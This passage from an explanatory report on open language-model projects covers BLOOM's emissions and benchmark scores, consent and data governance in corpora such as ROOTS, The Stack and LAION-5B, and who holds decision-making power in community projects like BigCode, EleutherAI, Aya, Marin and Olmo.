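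BLOOM used about a third more electricity than OPT-175B, but that electricity produced roughly a third as much carbon, 25 tonnes against 70. The difference comes from the French grid, which relies mainly on nuclear power and emits 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later family of models, gives 385 grams as the US average. At that rate, BLOOM's electricity would have produced about 167 tonnes, so an outside estimate that assumes the wrong location can be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM and attributes the gap from the published figures to its assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used.

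Luccioni and colleagues also measured BLOOM's emissions in use. Running it on 16 GPUs in a US data centre emitted about 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a day. At that rate, a single installation would take almost three and a half years to emit as much as the electricity used for training, which accounted for 25 tonnes, but a popular model needs many installations.

### How well BLOOM performed

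BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT-175B on seven English tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, using five differently worded instructions for each task. BLOOM was generally behind OPT when the models received no worked example. With one example, it was ahead on four tasks and level on the other three. But small leads mean little here, because both models' average scores were close to random guessing on most of the tasks.

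Liang and colleagues gave each model five examples in HELM, a broader set of English tests. BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT and several newer models from companies. The HELM results deserve more weight than the SuperGLUE results, since they cover more tasks and came from outside the team that built BLOOM. Together with the three-point loss in the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment, they suggest that multilingual training probably did hold BLOOM back in English to some extent, although Le Scao, Fan and colleagues suggest from the SuperGLUE results that it did not.

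BLOOM did better at the multilingual tasks BigScience built it for. It summarised text in several languages better than OPT, and with a single example it could translate between many pairs of languages. The table gives some of its scores, and higher is better. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation. M2M-100 is a specialised translation model, and the version in the Flores tests has only 615 million parameters. HumanEval measures how often a model writes a working program.

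| Test | BLOOM | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| WMT14, English to French | 34.2 | M2M-100: 43.8 |
| Flores, English to French | 45.0 | M2M-100: 42.0 |
| Flores, Swahili to English | 37.4 | M2M-100: 30.4 |
| Flores, English to Swahili | 20.5 | M2M-100: 26.9 |
| Flores, English to Yoruba | 2.6 | M2M-100: 2.2 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 15.5% | GPT-NeoX 20B: 15.4%; Codex-12B: 28.8% |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 55.5% | GPT-NeoX 20B: 41.2%; Codex-12B: 72.3% |

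The Yoruba score is so low that the translations were useless. Yoruba made up 0.006 per cent of the training data, and Swahili 0.02 per cent. Both are correctly counted among BLOOM's 46 training languages, but that is little guide to what a Yoruba speaker could do with the model. Given one attempt at each HumanEval programming problem, BLOOM did no better than GPT-NeoX, an open model about one-ninth its size. This is consistent with the view that BLOOM had more parameters than its training could make use of.

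### T0 and BLOOMZ

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and often fails to do what a user asks. Before BLOOM was ready, BigScience participants had developed a remedy called multitask fine-tuning. They wrote more than 2,000 templates that turned entries from existing data sets, for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review, into plain-language requests with answers. Fine-tuning on a subset of this collection produced T0, an English model that could handle new kinds of task without examples. T0 outperformed models ten times larger that lacked this training.

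After pretraining BLOOM, the team fine-tuned it on 83 data sets covering 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, and called the result BLOOMZ. Fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, less than 4 per cent of the number used in pretraining, and performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion.

Without examples, the original BLOOM scored close to chance on multilingual tests of whether one sentence follows from another (where chance is 33 per cent) and of what a pronoun refers to (where it is 50 per cent). BLOOMZ scored much higher on both, and on tests of choosing a sensible ending, although its fine-tuning had not included these tasks. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues present the scores in a chart and give no exact figures in their discussion. In programming, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 15.5 per cent for BLOOM to 12.1 per cent for BLOOMZ. The fine-tuning data contained many questions about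 code but few exercises in writing it.

For most users BLOOMZ was the more useful of the two, and it cost very little extra.

### BLOOM since its release

BLOOM was already behind the best English models in 2022, and the field soon moved away from its design. In early 2023 Meta presented the LLaMA models, some of which could run on a single GPU. Developers now train much smaller models on much more text, and BLOOM is no longer competitive with them in ability. K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, has less than a fifth of BLOOM's parameters but took about eleven times as much compute to train.

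BLOOM has lasted better as a research subject. BigScience's model page still offers the weights, with instructions for current software, and Unity, a university computing cluster in the United States, downloaded a copy for its users in September 2025. Researchers who estimate the footprint of other models use BLOOM to check their methods because few developers have published comparable measurements.

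## Consent and care for training data

Data governance means the rules on who may collect, use, share and withdraw training data. Any developer of a large model needs such rules, but they matter more for a project that publishes its data. Outsiders can then search the data for pirated books, private details and illegal material, which they cannot do with a company's private collection. But everyone who downloads the data also gets a copy of any such material, which the publisher cannot take back. Open projects have tried several ways to allow outside audits without spreading this material, and none has fully worked.

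### How volunteers built ROOTS

BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 data sets. Developers of earlier corpora had often gathered web pages in bulk and used software to filter them for quality. Le Scao and colleagues describe one corpus in which a list of banned words meant to remove pornography also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. BigScience wanted people who could read each language to choose its sources and decide how to clean them.

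The organisers started with eight of the world's most spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to join. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its processing.

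To find sources, BigScience ran hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers documented 252 sources, at least 21 for each category of language. Participants also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range of the larger languages. The home pages of catalogued sources brought the total to 614 sites, and the team found usable text for 539 of them in 18 snapshots of Common Crawl. After the team cleaned the text and dropped every site with less than two megabytes left, only 147 remained. The participants also added code from GitHub, but a bug in their program kept only files under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse code but requires people who distribute software built from it to share that software on the same terms.

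The chosen sources supplied 62 per cent of the corpus. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text based on Common Crawl's February 2021 snapshot. Laurençon and colleagues say the team used OSCAR because BLOOM would otherwise have been hard to compare with other large models, which had relied on crawled text, and because the team was about a third short of the text it wanted for its computing budget. They admit that using OSCAR conflicted with the project's commitment to consent, because it is nearly impossible to identify and ask everyone whose writing appears in a web crawl.

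Fluent speakers tuned the filters for OSCAR. Each filter calculates a number for a page and removes the page if the number is on the wrong side of a cutoff. The filter for repetitive text, for example, counts every sequence of n characters, adds up the counts of the k most common sequences, and divides by the total. It sets k to the square root of the number of different sequences, rounded down, so that very short or very long pages do not score high merely because of their length. With n = 3, the text "ok_ok_good_ok" contains 11 sequences, 9 of them different, so k is 3. The three most common occur 2, 2 and 1 times, which gives a ratio of 5/11.

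Other filters removed pages with too few function words such as "the" and "of", a common sign of machine-generated pages, or too many pornographic terms. Speakers kept insults, medical terms and words for race or sexual orientation off the list of pornographic terms, so a page could not fail merely for discussing those subjects. They set the cutoffs with a tool that showed what each setting would remove. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque pages, 17 per cent of the English and 49 per cent of the Bengali.

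The protection of personal data was cruder. A program masked text that looked like email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles or IP addresses, but only in the OSCAR text, which the team considered the riskiest part. This pattern matching could not detect people's names. Participants had built a tool that could find names in more than 100 languages, but they had too much text and too little time before training to use it. Laurençon and colleagues call the removal of personal data "far from exhaustive".

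The table shows what went into ROOTS by size, calculated from the byte counts that Le Scao and colleagues publish for each language.

| Languages | Text (gigabytes) | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| 13 programming languages | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| 9 Indic languages | 54.6 | 3.4% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.43 | 0.027% |

Twenty-one of the 46 human languages in ROOTS are Niger-Congo languages, but the corpus has about 1,100 times as much text in English as in all 21 combined. Its text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, totals 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel.

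One of BigScience's safeguards widened this gap. The team used OSCAR, the crawled 38 per cent of the corpus, only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the cutoffs. None of these was a Niger-Congo language, so OSCAR contributed no text in those languages. Dropping the rule might have brought in more African text, but language-identification software is less reliable for rare languages, so some of that text would probably have been in the wrong language.

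BigScience offered only 223 of the corpus's 498 components for download, and only to people who committed to its ethical charter. It withheld the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original custodians, though researchers could apply to study the whole corpus. The team could release part of the corpus because it had kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing. BLOOM is not a fully open model because the rest of its training data was not released for download.

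### The unfinished network of data custodians

BigScience's data governance group also designed a permanent system for sharing language data. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, describe it as a network of institutions in many countries, joined by contracts:

1. A data provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, signs an agreement with a data host that says what others may do with its text.
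2. The host stores the text and gives model developers access under another agreement, which passes on the provider's conditions.
3. Anyone who finds their private information or copyrighted work in the collection can ask the host to delete it.
4. Developers may not pass on copies, and may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time, so that deleted text disappears from their copies too.

Each host would ideally operate near its providers, so that a person with a complaint and the institution handling it would share a legal system and similar ideas of what counts as a fair request. A central Data Stewardship Organization would bring together all the parties, including the people whose text was in the collection. It would supply a standard licence for providers without lawyers and classify other licences so that hosts could combine text with different conditions, but it would not sign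 the contracts. Lawyers and advocacy groups would advise the organization.

The ban on passing on copies is the most important part of the design, and it is incompatible with open release as most people understand it. A project cannot give people a real right to withdraw their text while letting anyone download a permanent copy. As Jernite and colleagues argue, deletion means little if others can keep and spread their own copies. But researchers who want to reproduce a result need exactly the data the original team used, including anything its owners have since withdrawn.

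BigScience did not manage to set up the organisation. Le Scao and colleagues attribute this to the short time between the start of the project and the start of training. Jernite and colleagues cite the difficulty of writing contracts that respect the laws of every region involved. BigScience also had no legal entity, which probably made the task harder. The project did put some of the ideas into practice. It asked certain data owners, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and it published a template agreement between data providers and hosts.

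### BigCode: permissive licences and an opt-out

BigCode, a community project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced in September 2022, builds models that write computer code. Programmers often publish code with a licence, so BigCode could check the licence for permission instead of asking each programmer. Its data set, The Stack, at first contained only code from GitHub under permissive licences, which put few conditions on reuse. According to BigCode's paper *The Stack*, the first version accepted 18 licences. The next version, which held 6.4 terabytes, dropped three of these because they required some sharing on the same terms, and extended the list to 193.

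A permissive licence is a weaker form of consent than it looks, because many programmers chose theirs before anyone trained models on code. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, and write that they kept only licences without an attribution clause because a model cannot reliably credit the code it learned from. But BigCode accepted MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most common licences on GitHub according to Synced (2022), and both require people who redistribute the code to keep its copyright notice. BigCode partly made up for this with a search tool that shows users whether a model's output matches code in The Stack, and whose code it is.

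The licence check was also imperfect. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a newer data set that reuses part of The Stack, points out that BigCode looked for a licence at the top level of each repository (a project's folder of files on GitHub). The check could therefore miss a file copied in from elsewhere under stricter terms.

BigCode measured how much the licence rule reduced model performance. *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the data set, compares small models (350 million parameters) trained on different selections of Python code. Models trained only on permissively licensed code could match earlier published results on two programming tests, but models trained on code under all licences did much better.

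In November 2022 BigCode added "Am I in The Stack", a website where programmers can enter their GitHub name to see which of their repositories are in the data. If they object, they file a request through GitHub, which confirms that they own the repository, and BigCode leaves it out of the next version. Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, released in May 2023, and by then The Stack had been downloaded about 50,000 times. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the run and set a deadline of 20 November 2023 for opt-out requests. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These contained 22,066 files, less than 0.01 per cent of the data set.

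These numbers could mean that programmers did not mind, or that many had not heard of The Stack and so could not object. BigCode members interviewed or held workshops with 50 people in early 2023, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But they recruited these people through a research institute and events about open data, where support for sharing is likely to be high. Some of those who did opt out told BigCode that it should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair.

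Some people who objected could not opt out. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project complained that only someone with sufficient rights in the organisation could withdraw its repositories. A permissive licence also allows anyone to copy code into another repository, and the original author's opt-out request does not cover the copy.

An opt-out also takes time to have any effect. BigCode planned to release a new version of The Stack every three months and required users to switch to it. But according to the change log in Hugging Face's *The Stack*, version 1.2 covered requests made by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 those made before 29 July 2026. The code of a programmer who objected in March 2023 could have remained in the first generation of the data set for more than three years. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer who posts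 as arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 of the second generation after deleting the developer's code from version 2.1. StarCoder2 had already been trained on the older version. Hughes and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to remove specific information from a trained model, so opting out protects people only from later models.

BigCode relaxed its licence rule in 2024. The Stack v2 includes files for which the team found no licence, although under ordinary copyright law their authors had given nobody permission to copy them. Yet it leaves out code under licences like the GPL, which permit reuse on certain conditions. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they were unsure how those programmers felt about model training, and that there was relatively little such code. The same uncertainty applies at least as strongly to people who chose no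 licence. Whether training on their code is legal depends on exceptions to copyright such as fair use, which differ between countries.

Removing personal data from code took more work than removing it from ROOTS, because programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in their files. Search patterns and commercial software missed too many of these. BigCode therefore paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries, at a total cost of $39,000, to mark names, passwords and other private details in 12,000 samples. It used the results to train a detection model, which scored 90 per cent on a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms. BigCode then replaced the details the model found with placeholders before training StarCoder.

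Hugging Face has continued the series alone. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the cleaned version of The Stack v3 contains about 4.9 trillion tokens of code. It still includes files without a licence, and programmers can still opt out of later updates. Hugging Face has also published the raw collection of 113.7 terabytes. *stack-v3-full* warns that these files may contain emails, credentials and other personal data, and leaves it to users to remove them. For the first version, BigCode let only the project's stewards see the raw collection. Publishing the raw files helps researchers test better filters, but it also spreads the passwords that the cleaned version hides.

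### Books3 and LAION-5B

Two other open data sets contained material that should never have been there, and outsiders found it because the data was public.

The Pile, an English corpus that the volunteer group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, was unusually well documented, and its creators analysed which parts had their authors' consent. One part was Books3, about 197,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser had obtained from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books. EleutherAI named this source in its paper, but authors had no easy way to learn whether their work was included. In August 2023 Alex Reisner, writing for *The Atlantic*, extracted the titles and identified more than 170,000 of the books. The website that hosted Books3 took it down the same month, after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

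By then the books had spread well beyond EleutherAI. Meta had trained its first LLaMA models on Books3 and disclosed this in its paper, but it did not name the data sets it used for Llama 2. Whatever Meta's reasons, the episode gave every developer a motive for secrecy, since authors could complain only about data they knew of.

LAION-5B, a data set from the German non-profit LAION, contains more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He used the safety scores that LAION had published with the links to find likely cases, and compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse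 material, so he did not have to look at the images himself. The Stanford Internet Observatory put the number of known images in the hundreds, while Axios reported more than 1,000 in *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

In public chats, LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their software would pick up such images, according to a 404 Media report archived in the AI Incident Database. Thiel told the news site that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images would possess some of this material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it.

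LAION withdrew the data set. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. Because LAION distributes links instead of images, taking a picture off the web keeps it from anyone who downloads the collection later. That is an advantage over Books3, which contained the books themselves. But the original list of links could guide people to any abuse images still online, and removing links did not affect images that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

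Neither case suggests that private data sets are cleaner. Companies have gathered text and images from the same web, and outsiders cannot run Reisner's or Thiel's searches on their collections. But the audits came only after Books3 had been public for almost three years and LAION-5B for 21 months. A check before release would have prevented much more harm, and it could have included Thiel's comparison with known images.

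### Permission before training

Some newer projects try to settle permission before they train. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence. EleutherAI, which had released The Pile, was one of the institutions involved. The collection leaves out text under licences that forbid commercial use or changes, and it does not rely on opt-outs.

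To test it, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. This is good evidence that openly licensed text can be enough to train a competent model. But the Llama models dated from 2023, and the Comma models were well behind Qwen3, a recent model of similar size that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens.

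The Swiss model Apertus, from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, follows a looser rule, under which its developers use web pages unless the site has refused. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs may not collect. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied these refusals retroactively, removing a site's pages from older crawls if it had since barred AI crawlers. They also filtered out personal data and toxic text. To keep the model from reciting its training data, they skipped a small share of the tokens when calculating the corrections during training, so the model was never trained to reproduce whole passages word for word.

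Apertus comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. On multilingual tests it came close to the best fully open models of its time. This suggests that the rules did not reduce performance much, but the size of the effect is unknown because no otherwise identical model was trained without them. The rules also protect site owners, such as newspapers, better than people who write on someone else's site, because only the owner can change the site's robots.txt file.

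The larger drawback of asking for permission is that it leaves less text to train on. The Common Pile's eight terabytes amount to about two trillion tokens before cleaning, at roughly four bytes per token. Apertus had more than seven times as much text. A developer who accepts only openly licensed text must therefore train on far less text or repeat the same text many times.

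## Who decides in a community project

The organisers of BigScience called it "community-driven", and later projects have described themselves in similar terms. The phrase can mean that volunteers do much of the work, or that they make the decisions. Four questions help to tell these apart:

1. Who sets the goal, such as the kind of model, its size and its languages?
2. Who controls the computers?
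3. Who can stop a training run?
4. Who decides whether to release the weights, and on what terms?

A project is community-run to the extent that people outside the host organisation have a say on these matters that the host cannot overrule. Advice does not count, even if the host usually follows it.

Control of the computers matters more in model-building projects than in ordinary open-source software. Programmers who disagree with a software project's leaders can copy the code and continue without them, which gives the leaders a reason to listen. People who leave a model-building project can often take the code and the data, but they lose access to its several hundred GPUs. The decision to release a model also matters because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

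### Where outsiders can contribute

The broadest evidence comes from Linåker and colleagues' interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects. To find projects, they listed the 250 most downloaded base models on Hugging Face that others had adapted more than 100 times. No community-driven project stood out in this list, which suggests that community projects make few of the models people use most. They therefore added projects they already knew of, and 11 of the 17 interviewees came from these.

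The interviewees described six areas of collaboration: models, data, software, evaluation, computing, and non-technical work such as documentation. The areas differ in how much expertise they require and how easily one person's work fits with everyone else's. For example, a Polish speaker can write a good test question without knowing how the model works, while a change to the model's design affects the whole training run.

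These differences help to explain why participation is narrow at first and widens after release. An interviewee from SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, said it would be "very unoptimized to have like 300 people involved" in training. SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training, while its volunteers build data-collection tools and have given more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic text. Developers also do most fine-tuning before release internally, although some share checkpoints with trusted partners. Once Singapore's SEA-LION model was released, however, the Indonesian company GoTo could adapt it for a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese.

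Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five forms of governance.

| Form | Examples | Who usually has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama, SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | Olmo, SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from funders and partners |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Grassroots, with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, Bielik | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it |
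| Grassroots, with a company sponsor | BigScience | The company, on some occasions |

The study covers successful projects and includes only people who could speak for them, not ordinary volunteers or users. One of its four authors also worked at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects. The study is probably reliable on where formal authority lies, since project leaders have little reason to exaggerate their own control. It is weaker evidence of how much influence volunteers had in practice.

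### BigCode: two companies and 675 participants

BigCode is the best-documented successor to BigScience. It began when Harm de Vries of ServiceNow suggested a joint project to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face during a discussion in Utrecht. The two companies then signed a research collaboration agreement that, according to Hughes and colleagues, covered collecting code, building tests, and training and releasing models. Before they announced the project, the companies also chose to aim for a 12-billion-parameter model that matched OpenAI's Codex at writing programs. ServiceNow employees had already spent several months collecting code.

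BigCode's goal was already set when the project was announced in September 2022, so volunteers who joined later could influence how the project reached it. They needed a professional research background and time to commit. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants from 62 countries, about a third of them in the United States. This total includes some guest experts who had not formally applied.

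Participants could join any working group or task force and take part in its decisions. If a group could not agree, its lead arranged further discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie as a last resort. The committee also had to approve new groups. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, and everyone on the original core team that supported them worked for one of the two companies. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the committee overruled or bypassed a group.

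The companies also owned or rented all the computers. ServiceNow trained the small SantaCoder model on 96 GPUs, and Hugging Face supplied 512 newer GPUs for StarCoder, the main model. Training StarCoder's base version took 320,256 GPU hours, or about 26 days on all 512. That was 30 per cent of the GPU hours used for BLOOM, but still far more than volunteers could have paid for.

BigCode's other costs were modest. The companies contributed the equivalent of about six full-time employees for the length of the project, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time. Six full-time jobs spread evenly over 675 people would be roughly 20 minutes a week each, so a small minority of volunteers probably did most of the unpaid work. Hugging Face also paid the crowd-workers who labelled personal data, and ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on a meeting in New Orleans.

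BigCode's participants thus had a recognised role in technical decisions, but the hosts kept the last word on all four questions.

### EleutherAI: from chat server to institute

EleutherAI started without a host organization. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord in July 2020 for people who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

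*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership. Someone with an idea usually ran a first experiment alone, then recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing power. Almost all discussion took place in public channels, whereas BigScience used a Slack workspace that outsiders could not read. Some people with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

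In this period the volunteers chose their own goals and released their own models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in early 2022. But donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave, Google's TPU Research Cloud and Stability AI provided the computing power, and a donor could have ended a project by withdrawing its support. Relying on volunteers also slowed the work. Phang and colleagues report that people lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all.

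EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. Its leaders said they made the change because most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour job, The NonProfit Times reported. They expected it to let more than 20 people work on their research full time. In December 2026 EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Competition for staff may help explain why the institute has stayed small. The Living Library's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that companies have hired away employees for three or four times their pay.

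EleutherAI's Discord server is still public, and employees and volunteers work together there with little distinction between them. But the institute now asks people who want to learn about AI to mainly observe. Its staff have the final say over its two most widely used programs, one for training models and one for testing them, because a careless change could disrupt thousands of users. Volunteers still organise their own projects, and staff sometimes ask them to lead official ones. The institute has also stopped trying to build ever-larger models and now focuses on how models learn, how to test them and how to make open-weight models safer.

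### Aya and Marin

Aya, a family of multilingual models, had more than 3,000 contributors, the most of any project described here. Cohere for AI (now Cohere Labs), the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, hosted the project, which aimed to cover 101 languages. Many contributors supplied and checked data. An interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they had seen other models leave their languages out.

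Contributors decided how much to do and could take leading roles, such as coordinating the work on a language. Cohere for AI initiated the project and set its structure, pace and deadlines. It also chose Google's existing mT5 as the starting point for the first model, Aya 101. The volunteers' data therefore shaped the fine-tuning, but Google had already made the pretraining decisions. An interviewee called Aya's projects "clearly built by the community for the community", which fairly describes who did the work, though Cohere's staff ran the project. Linåker and colleagues call the sponsor a non-profit in one place and a company in another. After the release, the team set up a website so that people could keep contributing language data.

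Marin, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2024, lets outsiders take part at an earlier stage. It invites anyone to try out a new design, training method, data set or test. Contributors record each experiment, including those that fail, as an issue on GitHub, where others can comment, and they submit code for public review. An outsider can therefore object to a plan before anyone spends computing time on it, which is rarely possible at a company.

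Even after public review, someone with the authority to accept a change has to approve it, so the decision is not made by vote. Large training runs also require quick decisions. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the team starts with a solid recipe, monitors it closely and changes it during the run when necessary. The people watching the run are in the best position to make those changes. Google supplied the chips for Marin's first 8-billion-parameter model through its research programme. That model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on 14 of 19 tests, so working in public did not prevent a competitive result.

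Marin has since moved towards a professional staff, much as EleutherAI did. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026) reports that by October 2026 a non-profit called Open Athena was doing most of the development, with contributions from the community. The project's ambitions have not shrunk. In April 2026 its creator, the Stanford professor Percy Liang, gave a conference talk, *Marin* (Liang, 2026), on the open development of "frontier AI".

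### Olmo and Apertus

Olmo and Apertus have much fuller public records than most models, but institutions built both. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit with about 200 staff, makes Olmo. Outsiders can study and reuse nearly everything Ai2 publishes, but its managers decide what to train next, within what its funders will pay for.

Those limits became visible in March 2026, when Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that research on extremely large open models was very hard to do in a non-profit, and that the board had to consider whether such research was the best use of charitable money. Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo, then joined Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links the departures to Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI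 to expensive general-purpose models.

Ai2 has nevertheless continued the series. It has a five-year, $152 million programme to build open models for science, backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout their training. Their small size is only weak evidence of a retreat from large models, since Ai2 designed them for experiments that researchers can afford to repeat. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's fine-tuning until he left in 2026, concedes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models performed far worse than the best ones. He argues that their value is that they let other researchers study training in detail. Outsiders can do that without any say in how Ai2 is run.

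The Swiss consortium behind Apertus, which released version 1.5 in July 2026, uses a machine operated by one of its members, the national supercomputing centre. Unlike EleutherAI or Marin, it therefore does not depend on computers donated by a company. Public ownership makes the consortium answerable to the Swiss state, and so indirectly to voters, but this gives much looser control than a seat on a committee that approves a training run.

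### Participation and speed

The table applies the four questions to each project. Few projects publish a rule on who may halt a run, so most entries in that column are inferred from who operated or supplied the computers. Some entries on release are also inferred, from who managed the project.

| Project | Sets the goal | Controls the computers | Can stop a run | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
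| BigScience | Hugging Face and French partners in outline; participants in detail | French public bodies | Hugging Face, or the supercomputer's stakeholders by veto | A working group that included outsiders, under Hugging Face's final authority |
| BigCode | ServiceNow and Hugging Face | The two companies | The two companies | The two companies, after discussion in the groups |
| EleutherAI, 2020–22 | The volunteers on each project | Donors; volunteers shared out the time | The volunteers or a donor | The volunteers |
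| EleutherAI, 2026 | Staff; volunteers for their own projects | Staff, with outside support | Staff | Staff, for official models |
| Aya | Cohere for AI | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere |
| Marin | The core team, after public discussion | The core team, on chips from Google | The core team or Google | The core team |
| Olmo | Ai2, within its funders' limits | Ai2 | Ai2 | Ai2 |
| Apertus | The Swiss consortium | The national supercomputing centre | The consortium | The consortium |

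Hosts have a practical reason to keep this control. An EleutherAI interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's government "by committee" took a lot of work and time. BigCode, with its tie-breaking committee, released StarCoder a little over seven months after its announcement, while BigScience took more than 14 months from its opening event to the release of BLOOM. But the comparison favours BigCode, because ServiceNow had collected the data before the announcement, StarCoder was much smaller than BLOOM, and the organisers could learn from BigScience.

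A project can involve many people without slowing down. Aya's 3,000 contributors could work in parallel because one person's data entry did not depend on another's. Phang and colleagues found that openness made EleutherAI faster, since newcomers could read a project's full history and ideas could quickly become experiments. Delays come mainly from requiring many people to agree on one decision, and pretraining involves many such decisions. A sensible compromise is to consult widely on the goal, the data and the conditions for release, which take fairly long to settle anyway, and leave the daily running of the computers to a small team. BigScience tried something close to this, but had to rush some of the consultation to meet its deadline.

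### Did outsiders have a binding say over release?

Every host in the table kept the final say over release. BigScience came closest to giving outsiders a binding say, because it let a working group that included people from outside Hugging Face decide by consensus who could download BLOOM. But the company's chief scientific officer had final authority over the project, according to Linåker and colleagues, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators.

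EleutherAI's volunteers controlled their releases before 2023 because no employer could overrule them. But the group had no formal membership, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote or how an objector could block a release, and in practice the people who had built a model controlled its release.

Whether to release the model was hardly a question in most of these projects. BigCode's founding agreement already provided for releasing models. Many volunteers join such projects because they want open models to exist, so giving them a vote would make a project more democratic but not necessarily more cautious. Linåker and colleagues were struck by how little their interviewees said about safety, apart from copyright and data licensing.

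Outsiders have gained firmer rights over training data through BigCode's opt-out and Apertus's rule on robots.txt, but BigCode's own participants had no comparable power to hold back StarCoder's release.

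## Training one model on many people's computers

In every project described so far, whoever operated or donated the computers could end the training run. Decentralised training spreads the work over computers in many places, joined by ordinary internet links. A community could use it to train a large model without a host's cluster, but if the computers had enough different owners, there might be nobody who could stop the run. Groups have now trained competent models this way, though these are far smaller than the best conventionally trained ones, and a company has coordinated each of the largest runs.

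### Why ordinary training needs one place

BLOOM's eight copies combined their corrections after every training step, and developers still usually train large models this way. The corrections take up about as much space as the weights, and no copy can start its next step until the exchange is complete (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). If a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs that hold its different parts must also pass intermediate results back and forth. The chips therefore communicate several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

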